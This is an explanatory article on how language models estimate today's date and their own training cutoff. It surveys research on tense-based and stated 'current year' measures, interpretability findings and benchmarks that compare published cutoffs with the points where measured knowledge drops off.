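# Language models' beliefs about the current date and their own training cutoff

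## Why must a language model guess today's date?

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that step, one token after another. The developer trains the model on text that ends at some date, releases it weeks or months later, and leaves it unchanged while customers use it for a year or more. The model's output therefore depends on assumptions about today's date and about when its training text ends, and both are often wrong.

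Most requests, such as sorting a list, don't depend on the date. But someone who asks in December 2026 how old a person born in May 1990 is should be told 36, and a model that thinks it is December 2025 will answer 35. The same error affects questions about the latest version of a piece of software, the time left before a deadline, and which tax rules apply. It also affects any forecast, because a forecaster has to know which events are still ahead.

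### How a model is made

Training starts with a network whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, are random. The training software feeds in text, compares the network's prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token.

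Training does not involve a clock. Some documents carry their date, as a newspaper report or a court judgment does. A recipe or a forum reply often has none, or loses it when a crawler strips the page down to its text. Developers usually shuffle the documents as well, so their order carries little information about when people wrote them. The documents also come from many sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, drawn from sources that include public web archives, pages that the company's own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026, licensed datasets, users' chats, the output of other AI models, and physical texts that the company acquired.

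A base model makes a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers fix this with post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that each of its newest models went through pretraining on large and varied datasets, then "substantial post-training". Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people or automatic graders prefer, tends to follow.

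Post-training also changes how models answer questions about the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford tracked OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, through successive stages of training. The year a model named as the current one depended on the prompt's wording before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but not after.

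The developer then freezes the model's weights. OpenAI, for instance, offers "snapshots" of its models so that customers can lock in a version whose behavior stays the same, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. Developers could in principle keep training a model after release. On the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they state the latest date on which they collected data and whether they continue training the model on new data after that date. Anthropic's form for Opus 5 gives a date and mentions no continued training.

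A frozen model is a fixed function, so the same prompt produces the same probabilities on the first day of service and on the last. If the answer to a question should change over time, the prompt has to include something that reflects the change.

### Three dates in one phrase

It is easy to confuse the date of the document a model is continuing, the date data collection ended, and the date someone is using the model. These dates can be years apart, so "the election next year" can refer to different elections depending on which date it is counted from.

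Suppose a base model has to continue an American newspaper column from October 2019 that mentions "the election next year." The phrase means the 2020 presidential election, and a good predictor infers this from the names in the column, regardless of when the developer built the model. Now suppose data collection for the model ended in June 2026. Counting from that date, next year is 2027, when France is due to elect a president. But if, in February 2027, an American asks a chatbot with the same weights about "the election next year," they mean the 2028 presidential election.

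Pretraining gives a model practice only in the first kind of dating, where "now" is whenever the writer was writing. A chatbot needs the third kind. Leaving aside fiction and misdated pages, its training documents were all written by the end of data collection, but its conversations with users all take place after that.

A model's training cutoff is blurry. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, a single date or month when they say the training data ends. For Opus 5 that is May 2026, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But in its summary for the European Union, Anthropic describes many datasets "with varying publication and cut-off dates", some of which it was still collecting in July 2026, when the model went on sale. Both statements can be true, because a small number of pages from July would not teach the model much about that month. Anthropic's specification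 pages list a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately. Researchers have had to test how reliable such figures are.

### From cutoff to retirement

For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists both of the model's cutoffs as June 2026 and its release date as September 1, 2026. Anthropic promises not to retire the model before September 1, 2027.

On its first day in service, the model was two months past the end of its training data. On December 5, 2026, it was five months past the end of its data and three months past its release. If Anthropic withdraws it on the earliest day allowed, it will still be answering questions 14 months after its data ends. On each of those days, the correct answer to "what is today's date?" is a date after the training data ends.

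Two months is a short gap by recent standards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, the predecessor came out on June 9, 2026, with training data ending in January. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's cutoff as April 30, 2026, and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, began offering the model on September 8, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page. The gaps below are in full months, counted from the end of the cutoff month.

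| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release | Gap on December 5, 2026 | Gap at earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (on Amazon's cloud) | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | 4 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months | 5 months | 14 months |

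Some models stay in use far longer than this. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, whose training data runs to August 2023, alongside Fable 5, which Anthropic released nearly three years after that cutoff.

Even a model that knew its exact training cutoff would have to estimate how long its developer took to release it and how long it had been in use since then. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), but Anthropic released the Opus and Sonnet models in September and the Haiku model in October.

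### What can tell a model the date

The easiest remedy is to give the model the date. Most chat products use a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation, and it often includes today's date. Van Adrichem and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 as one example of a model with the date in its system prompt. This remedy works only if the surrounding software fills in the correct date.

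Models are often used without any such text. Anthropic reports some of its safety tests separately for its own site, claude.ai, where a system prompt applies, and for its API, where it adds no instructions. The API is the service through which programmers build Claude into their own products. If a programmer uses an API and doesn't add the date, the model has no information about the date beyond what it learned in training.

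A model can also use tools to work out the date. OpenAI lists web search and a hosted shell, a command line on a remote computer, among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports. A shell can normally read the computer's clock, while a web search shows that today is no earlier than the date of the newest genuine page it returns. But a model that immediately gives a confident wrong date may never use these tools.

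Users can also supply the date, directly or in passing ("I'm filing my taxes for 2026"). The date may be wrong or part of a story, so a model has to work out whether to accept it. Some models reject a correct date because it is later than the one they assume.

Without any of these sources, the model can still estimate the date from clues in the conversation, such as an email header, the name of an officeholder or a program's version number. Like search results, most of these clues fix only the earliest possible date. A line stamped November 20, 2026 in an error log shows that the conversation is taking place on that day or later, possibly a week or a year later. People also often ask about old documents, so a contract from 2014 in the prompt is poor evidence that the year is 2014.

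When someone asks a model "What year is it?" through an API, with no system prompt and no tools, the input contains only that question and perhaps some formatting markers. The model must otherwise rely on what it learned in training, including which years appear often in the text, which verb tenses surround them, which years appeared in the SFT examples, and anything the developer taught it about its own cutoff. Any year it gives is therefore an estimate, even when it states the year flatly.

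### What "belief" means here

In the study of models' assumed dates, saying that such a model believes it is 2025, for example, can mean simply that its output reliably fits 2025 and fits other years worse. This claim doesn't depend on whether the model has an inner life, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

Van Adrichem and colleagues use two tests to find which year a model takes to be the current one. In one, they ask the model to name the year using ten differently worded prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year that opens with that year. They record the year the model produces for each prompt when it always picks the most likely next token, then average the ten results and round to get the declarative current year.

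The prompts in the other test never mention the present. The researchers give the model the words "In 1960 there" and look at its probabilities for the next word. If "was" is likely, the model is treating 1960 as past. They repeat this for each year *y* in a range, such as 1950 to 2050, and add up the probability of the past forms ("was", "were") and, separately, that of the present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). The associative current year is the first *y* for which p*ᵧ*(past) < p*ᵧ*(future). In each of the 13 base models tested, those five words took more than 90 percent of the probability on average, so the two sums leave out little. The method has the advantage of working on base models, which were never trained to answer questions and often do it badly.

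The test groups the present and future together because English uses the same verb forms for both. "In 2027 there is" could begin a description of the current year or of an election scheduled for next year. The test therefore finds where the past ends, to the nearest year, but cannot separate the current year from later ones.

Other behavior can also be evidence of what a model believes about the date, including the age it computes from a birth date or the year it adds to a search query. These signs can conflict. A model may answer 2026 when someone asks for the year and still continue "In 2025 there" with "will", as if 2025 were in the future. Some philosophers would not call this a belief, since a person who did the same would seem confused about what they thought. The word can still be used in measurement, but a claim about what year a model believes it is remains incomplete unless it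 includes the test that produced the answer.

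## What year does a model assume when nothing tells it?

The year a model assumes depends on how it is tested. In experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, the verb test gives 2023 for the base model OLMo2-1B, which has about a billion weights and training data ending that year. When the same model is asked to name the current year, its ten answers average 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), all ten answers are 2023. Much of the detailed evidence on this question comes from open models like this one, which are small enough for a university group to analyze and retrain.

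### Keeping the date out of the prompt

Withholding the date from an open chat model takes some care because the model's chat template may add today's date to the prompt automatically. The template is a short script, released with the model, that puts each user message into the format used in training. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) lists Llama, SmolLM3, gpt-oss, Granite and Mistral among the model families whose default templates add the date. The Granite and Mistral templates put it in the default system message, so it disappears if a programmer supplies a different one.

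When an experimenter asks such a model for the year, a correct answer may therefore come from the computer's clock rather than from the model's own assumption. *The Date You Didn't Set* also reports a screening of 69 papers from major AI conferences whose title or abstract names Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 or gpt-oss. In 16 of them, the researchers ran a model through a template that inserts the date by default, and their published code showed no sign of switching this off. Base models avoid the problem because researchers normally give them plain text without a template.

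Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* (2026), an informal poll by an AI vendor, asked ten models on March 27, 2026 what year it was, with 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027 as the options. Five chose 2024, two chose 2025 and three chose 2026. Mistral Large defended 2024 because the Paris Olympics "are scheduled for this year". Of the three that were right, o3 referred to a date at the top of the conversation, and Sonar Reasoning Pro cited both a supplied date and web pages. It isn't clear whether the other models received the date too. The poll gives only a rough idea of how commercial models behave, since it asked one multiple-choice question once and the list of options was itself a hint.

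### The year implied by verbs

In the associative test, a model is prompted with "In [year] there", and its current year is the first one for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more likely to come next than "was" and "were". Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the test on 13 base models and compared each result with the date the model's training data ends.

The test was off by an average of 0.85 years. Adding a month to the prompt ("In [year] [month] there") reduced the average error to 0.75 years. An older method, which looks for the month whose text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

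| Base model | Training data ends | Associative year | Associative year and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |

Four of the 13 models got the year right, seven were off by one and two were off by two. Eight of the nine misses were too early. Only OLMo2-7B was late, and its result with months is strange. Because the test takes the first month for which a model favors present and future forms, OLMo2-7B must have favored "was" and "were" for every earlier month, including all of 2025 through 2028. Yet with the year alone it switches at 2024. The prompt's unidiomatic word order ("In 2026 March there") may have contributed, although the other 12 models made no comparable error with it. OLMo2-7B accounts for 61 of the 117 months of total error, and the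 average error of the other 12 models is under five months.

The 13 models also cover few cutoff dates. Five have data ending in September 2020, five in December 2023, and three in the first half of 2023. None has data ending in 2021 or 2022, or after 2023. The test therefore works well at roughly two points in time, on models that were already old by 2026. Models with the same cutoff can also give different dates. Two of the three Pythia models give January 2021, and the largest gives July 2020.

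Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the exact wording by trying six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". Many more verbs than "was" and "is" can follow these openings, so the researchers added up the probabilities of the past and non-past forms of a long list of verbs from a dictionary file, leaving out words like "read" and "hit" that look the same in both. The switch from past to present still appeared.

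They also put the verb before the year, using 12 pairs of sentences such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]" and "The mood is celebratory in [year]". Since the tense was now fixed before the year appeared, they compared the probabilities of whole sentences. In all six models they tested this way, the probability of both versions rose toward the cutoff and dropped sharply there. The drop marks the end of the data, but it is a somewhat different signal, because it reflects how rare years beyond the cutoff are in the training text in any tense.

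All of these prompts are in English. The method relies on verbs that change form with tense, so it would have to be adapted for a language like Mandarin, whose verbs don't.

### Where the associative year comes from

A model could pass this test without representing today's date. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 sentences that begin "In 2022 there". People writing in 2021 or 2022 mostly continued with "will" or "are", and people writing in 2023 mostly continued with "were". If 600 of the 1,000 sentences use the past tense, the model learns to favor it by about 60 to 40, and 2022 counts as past. Nearly all sentences about 1960 use the past tense, and nearly all sentences about 2040 use the future tense. The model's preference switches near the end of the data because little of the data was written after those years.

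Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this idea by building two tables of counts from a large sample of OLMo 2's training data, which is public. One table counts only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The other counts every sentence that contains "in [year]" and one of the five verbs anywhere. They cut sentences at 20 words because some web text runs on for hundreds of words without a full stop. They then applied the definition of the associative current year to each table's counts, as if the table were a model.

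OLMo 2 is also useful because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained it in two stages, first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, higher-quality curated mix. If the associative year comes from the text, it should change when the text does.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
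| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The year moved later in both models and both tables of counts. Van Adrichem and colleagues also measured OLMo2-1B at many points during training. Its associative year was between 2020 and 2022 throughout stage 1 and 2023 or 2024 throughout stage 2, and it remained there through post-training. A comparatively small amount of late text moved it by two years.

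The counts also resemble the models' behavior across the whole range of years, not only at the crossing point. The comparison uses cross-entropy, a score that is lower when two probability distributions are more alike. Against the counts of the exact phrase, the OLMo 2 models scored between 0.34 and 0.36. A baseline that uses how common each verb is, but not the year, scored 0.12 to 0.40 worse. The looser counts fit less closely (0.61 to 0.78) but also scored better than their baseline every time.

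This correlation is good evidence that the associative year comes from the statistics of the text, but the two stages differ in more than their dates, and the counts cover only a sample of each. Pretraining a model from scratch on text with altered years would be a more decisive test, but it is expensive.

Research on how models represent dates internally suggests the same. Language models represent the months as a circle and historical years as a smooth curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these shapes to a pattern in text, where how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this pattern produces the shapes in simple models that assign one vector to each word, and their predictions also match large language models.

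The shapes are also hard to destroy. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appear together, the months still formed a circle. They prove that this happens when an underlying variable governs all the word co-occurrence counts. A season, for instance, affects how often "July" appears with "beach" and "harvest" as well as with "August". If years work in the same way, a model learns the order of 2021, 2022 and 2023 from an enormous number of word pairings. That would explain why post-training, which uses much less text, does not change the associative year. Karkada and colleagues did not study verb tense or any notion of the present, so the link to the current year is an inference.

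### The year a model states

The table tracks OLMo2-1B's declarative current year, the average of its ten answers, through training. The second column gives the most common year in each stage's data, based on counts of the phrase "In [year]". The last column gives the average probability the model assigned to the year it answered.

| OLMo2-1B | Most common year in the data | Declarative year | Probability |
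|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining stage 1 | 2008 | 2015 ± 2.3 | 4.3% |
| After pretraining stage 2 | 2010 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% |
| After SFT | 2023 | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60.0% |

Before SFT, the declarative year doesn't match the end of the data, and it doesn't reliably match the most common year in the data either. An average like 2011 hides how far apart the individual answers were, and the model may never have answered 2011.

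This makes sense for a base model. One of the ten prompts reads "Write a story. Story: The year is", and a story can begin in 1985 or 2045. Even "Today, the year is" could come from a document of any age. A base model that continues such text isn't reporting on its own situation, so there's no reason to expect its answers to agree. Van Adrichem and colleagues also mention that it took considerable effort to find ten prompts that OLMo2-1B would answer with a year both before and after SFT, so the set may suit other models less well.

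After SFT, all ten answers become 2023 in both the 1B and 7B models, and the probability the models assign to them rises about tenfold. Later stages of post-training leave the declarative year roughly unchanged.

SFT could do this in two ways. It might teach the model to answer questions, so that it consistently gives whatever year it picked up in pretraining. Or it might show the model many examples that mention 2023. To distinguish between these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again on altered versions of its SFT dataset, Tulu 3, and trained a control model on the unaltered data. The control model answered 2023 on every prompt, with a probability of 47.5 percent.

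In one version they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the dataset. The resulting model answered nine of the prompts with a year, and the year was always 2021, though the model assigned it a probability of only 19 percent. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers agree, but not to make them 2023.

The 2021 must come from pretraining, because no four-digit years remained in the SFT data. It equals the 1B model's associative year after stage 1, though this may well be a coincidence. It doesn't match the finished base model's associative year (2023), the most common year in either stage (2008 and 2010) or the average of the base model's answers (2011).

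In the other versions, the researchers kept every example and shifted each number between 1000 and 9999 by a fixed amount. They trained eight models, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years ahead. The declarative year moved by exactly the shifted amount in seven models and was off by one year in the eighth. The model whose data had turned 2023 into 2223 answered 2223. The associative year stayed near 2020 in five of the eight models. Attempts to change the date by other means also meet this resistance.

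The shifting was crude because it changed prices, distances and populations as well as years, and five of the eight models gave no year on some prompts. Still, the errors were at most one year across a range of more than two centuries, which leaves little doubt that the years in the SFT data determine which year this model outputs.

When a chatbot has no other information about the date, the year it states may therefore depend on which examples its developer put in the SFT dataset. A developer who reuses an old dataset on a newly pretrained base model could get an assistant that names an old year, even if its knowledge is recent. This prediction goes beyond the experiments, because the retrained models all had a billion weights and the largest commercial models go through far longer post-training.

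### Looking for the present in facts

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 models with two methods of working out the date from events, and neither gave a clear answer.

One experiment replaced the year in the verb test with one of 29 events dated from 2010 to 2028, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". If the models had recalled each event's date and compared it with an assumed present, the verbs should have switched to present or future forms for the later events. Instead, the past tense dominated throughout, even for events after the data ended, and SFT made this stronger. One plausible reason is that people seldom write "During the Olympics, there" about Games that haven't happened.

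In the other, they asked for the most recent instance of something that recurs, such as the latest host of the Winter Olympics. A model that names PyeongChang has answered as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. They used 18 such facts with three phrasings each and graded every answer by hand.

The base models gave the answer that was correct at the cutoff 4 percent of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81 percent of the time, and in the rest of the cases they named someone or something that had never held the title. After SFT, the models declined to answer 54 percent of the time and gave an up-to-date answer 25 percent of the time. Here too a base model is continuing a document of unknown age, so an older answer may be a good prediction of the text even if it is out of date.

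In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a method from psychology, asking 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years between 1525 and 2524 from 0 to 1, a million ratings per model. People tell nearby things apart more easily than distant ones, so 1610 and 1620 seem closer together than 2010 and 2020. If models do the same, they should rate the years around their present as least alike. To find that region, the researchers slid a five-year window along the range and looked for the lowest average similarity.

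A reasonably clear minimum appeared in only five of the models:

- Llama 3.1 70B: 2010
- Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2011
- Qwen2.5 14B: 2012
- Qwen2.5 72B: 2020
- GPT-4o: 2024

The companies released all of these models within about a year of each other, so the 14-year spread probably doesn't reflect differences in the dates the models assume. The verb test gives 2022 for the 8B model in the same Llama 3.1 family. Li and colleagues caution that other factors affect these estimates, since a year is also a number and a string of digits. They use 2025 as a fixed reference point in the rest of their analysis. Their study is still one of the few attempts to find which year large commercial models implicitly treat as the present, and it suggests that this is hard to do without access to the weights.

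People normally take "December" without a year to mean the most recent December. The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the title question, and also when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behaved similarly.

In another test, GPT-4.1 always answered yes when asked whether the people ruling Germany on December 7 were Nazis, but only 20 percent of the time when the date was December 12. The post suggests that the model associates December 7 with the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. These were ad hoc tests with peculiar questions, and a word like "still" may make the questions sound like a history quiz. But a model that applied its stated year wherever a date was missing would say that mammoths are extinct.

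### What happens inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues also studied how OLMo2-7B chooses a tense based on a year. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. Earlier research had traced how models recall facts, such as how the vector for a city comes to carry information about its country. Van Adrichem's team suspected that, in the same way, the vector for a year comes to carry information about whether the year is "past" or "not past".

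To test this, the researchers searched for a single direction in the space of these vectors that carries the information. For example, they run the model on the prompts "In 1960, there" and "In 2035, there". While it processes the 1960 prompt, they replace the part of the year's vector that lies along the chosen direction with the corresponding part from the 2035 prompt, and leave everything else unchanged. If the next word changes from "was" to "will", the direction carries what the model uses to choose the tense. A search procedure adjusts the direction until these swaps succeed as often as possible, and the researchers then test it on pairs not used in the search.

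They found a direction that works from layer 4 to layer 22, at the last token of the year. OLMo 2 splits a year like 2002 into "200" and "2". An arbitrary direction succeeded in 14 percent of cases, which is the share of test pairs where both years called for the same tense. The search found no such direction in a network with random weights. Swapping in words that aren't years, from prompts such as "In summary there", never succeeded more than 46 percent of the time.

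The researchers also replaced a year's vector with the vector for 1789 from the arithmetic prompt "999 - 1 + 1789 is". This worked more than 90 percent of the time up to layer 8, but only 15 percent of the time by layer 24. The early layers seem to represent a four-digit number of a certain size, which the model treats as a date only in later layers.

The direction encodes the year mentioned in the prompt, or which side of the boundary that year falls on. Swapping it changes which year the sentence is about but doesn't move the boundary. The experiment therefore doesn't locate a stored value for "now". There may not be one, because the boundary could consist only of learned associations between each year and the verbs used with it.

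A cruder technique gave similar results. The researchers set the output of one component to zero over five neighboring layers, at one token, and recorded how much the verb probabilities changed. The largest changes came from the early layers at the year and from the later layers at the last word of the prompt, where the model chooses the verb. The final digit mattered more for future years, which makes sense because the tense is already clear from "196" but not from "202".

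They then applied this technique to the stated year. They asked for either today's date or the current year, each as a question and as a label for the model to complete, such as "Current year:". Each of the four wordings came in ten versions with worked examples in front. The tokens and layers that mattered varied with the wording. Often the most influential token was the first one in the prompt, whatever it was, probably because models tend to direct spare attention there. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the stated year has no consistent pathway and does not share one with the verbs.

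The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the positive finding about verbs. The researchers did not run the more sensitive search for a direction on the stated year. They also appear to have used the base model, which needed worked examples to produce a year and had no settled year to trace. In the verb task, the model is given a year and chooses a tense, whereas here it has to produce the year itself, so even a system with a unified sense of time might use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

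There is independent evidence that models don't handle years in one place. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year (Real Madrid for 2010, Juventus for 2020). They blocked particular tokens from reading the year in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each.

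The year in the prompt affected the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, information about the year moved into the tokens of the player's name. From the middle layers on, it also moved directly to the last word of the prompt. When Niwa and colleagues copied the name's vector from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, the prediction shifted toward the 2010 club.

They also checked whether the year adds the same component to every name. Such a shared component recovered at most about a quarter of the effect, and most of the effect is specific to the person or thing named. All of these prompts state a year, so they can't show which year a model assumes without one. But the results make it less likely that an assumed year is stored in one place that every other computation uses.

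### One belief or two

After SFT, the verb test and the direct question both point to 2023 as the year OLMo2-1B assumes. Philosophers who have thought about beliefs in language models would want more than these two results before saying that the model believes it is 2023.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as something like a belief: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output. Coherence includes giving the same answer when a question is rephrased. The base model fails this requirement badly, because its ten answers disagree with each other and with its verbs. Judged only by its behavior, the fine-tuned model passes.

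Herrmann and Levinstein look at models' internals because they doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs. Internally, the year a model names and the year its verb tenses imply seem to have different origins and pathways. The two years could agree only because the SFT data often mentions 2023 and the web corpus ends that year. They differ in a model whose SFT data was moved back 18 years, which names 2005 as the current year but uses the past tense for everything before 2020.

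That model could be said to have two beliefs. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) defends describing people this way, using an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north to south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis would have pointed one way for north on the train and another way on the street. No single map explains both responses, but each belief explains some of what Lewis did. Egan argues that theories of belief should allow for this, since people don't use all their beliefs in everything they do.

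The description fits the shifted model well, but with enough fragments, any inconsistent behavior could pass for a set of beliefs. The description is informative only if someone can predict which fragment will govern which task. For language models, the two tasks matched to fragments so far are choosing a verb tense after a stated year and answering direct questions about the date.

A skeptic could say instead that only the stated year is a belief about the present, and that the verbs are a habit. Someone who writes last year's date on a form in January doesn't believe it's still last year. On this view, the associative test measures a pattern the model absorbed from English text. Its result lands near the cutoff, which is useful to researchers but isn't evidence of what the model takes the date to be.

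The stated year doesn't look like much of a belief either. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) judge how deeply a model believes a claim by whether the claim carries over to related tasks, survives challenges, and resembles true statements in the model's internal representations. They planted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Claims they put in the prompt carried over to other tasks, but the model abandoned them when challenged. Claims they taught through thousands of invented documents often held up.

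Even then, the results could be uneven. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it.

By these standards, the year that SFT installs is shallow in at least one respect, because changing it usually doesn't change the model's verb tenses. The associative year is more durable, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether it affects anything beyond grammar. Neither year has been shown to affect tasks users care about, such as working out someone's age or counting the days to a deadline. A simple experiment would be to take the model that says it is 2005 but uses verb tenses as if it were 2020, and ask it how old someone born in 1990 is.

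## Do models know where their own training data ends?

A model that knew where its training data ended would at least know the earliest date it could be now. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding where the training data ends for 35 models: looking up the cutoff the developer published, asking the model, and testing what the model knows. These methods often give different dates. In its results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, OpenAI's date is July 2024, the model answers September 2021, and its knowledge of the news drops off in September 2023.

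### What developers publish

Some developers publish no training cutoff. *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of whether AI agents look for newer information when they need it, states each model's cutoff in its system prompt. It found no published date for Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K2.6, so the prompts for those models gave a guess of January 2026, the latest cutoff that any developer in the study had reported.

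Other developers publish more than one date. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff" for Claude Haiku 4.5, meaning the date "through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Its help page gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. Both dates can be right, but someone who reads only one of the pages could be five months off about when the training data ends or how far the model's reliable knowledge extends.

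Reported cutoff dates also change as people copy them. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, lists June 2024 as the cutoff for gpt-oss-120b, a month earlier than the date in LLMLagBench.

### Looking for the drop

To measure where a model's knowledge ends, Pęzik and colleagues gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They manually removed any question that a well-informed person could have answered before the event, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which left 1,713 questions, or about seven a week. A suitable question would be "Whom did a gunman kill outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024?" (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare).

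The model under test has to answer briefly and write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, compares the answer with a reference answer and scores it 2 for a full match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On a sample of 500 questions, DeepSeek-V3's scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

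The scores should drop at the event date where the training data ends. An algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) locates the drop by cutting the series into segments and representing each segment by its average score. Every extra cut improves the fit, so the algorithm applies a fixed penalty per cut and keeps only cuts that improve the fit by more than the penalty. It can find several cuts or none. It found none for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scored close to 0 throughout.

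xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 on events from the start of 2021 to November 18, 2024, where PELT places a first cut. It places a second on January 1, 2025. Over the same stretch, the share of questions the model declined rose from 6.5 to 77 percent. The first cut matches the November 2024 cutoff that xAI states. But when Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023 (their table has October). Anyone who relied on that answer would have assumed the model didn't know a year of news that it knew about as well as any other year's.

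The Llama models show the reverse pattern. Meta states a December 2023 cutoff for Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and the models give the same date when asked. The test finds the last cut for both 70B versions at September 3, 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues conclude that the cutoff was probably October 2023. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the only cut is in March 2023, close to the April 2023 date from the verb test on its base model. All of these models have the same stated cutoff, so the small one probably retained less of its training data about the later months.

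| Model | Developer's date | Model's answer | Cuts found by LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
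| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower subject. Jia gave each model only a date and asked how the market had moved afterward, 20 times for each month from 2005 to mid-2026. Jia defined the effective cutoff as the last month for which a model recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. Three small models gave outcomes for every month but were right no more often than chance, so Jia assigned them no cutoff. Developers give a cutoff date for seven of the remaining 12.

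| Model | Developer's date | Measured by Jia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Five of the seven measured dates are three to eight months early. For the two Claude models, the table uses the cautious, "reliable" dates. Haiku 4.5's measured date is nine months early when compared with the end of its training data.

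These measurements are approximate. When Jia varied the one-tenth threshold, nine of the 12 cutoffs moved by at most a month, but Kimi-K2.6's moved by up to nine months. Changing how randomly the models sampled their answers moved one cutoff by four months. GPT-5.4-mini was one month late, which is well within that noise.

### When "I don't know" hides knowledge

Both tests count a refusal as ignorance. But developers train assistants to decline questions about events after a certain date, and a model may decline even when its training data covers the event. In that case, the test measures the cutoff date the model learned in post-training, which can be earlier than the end of its data.

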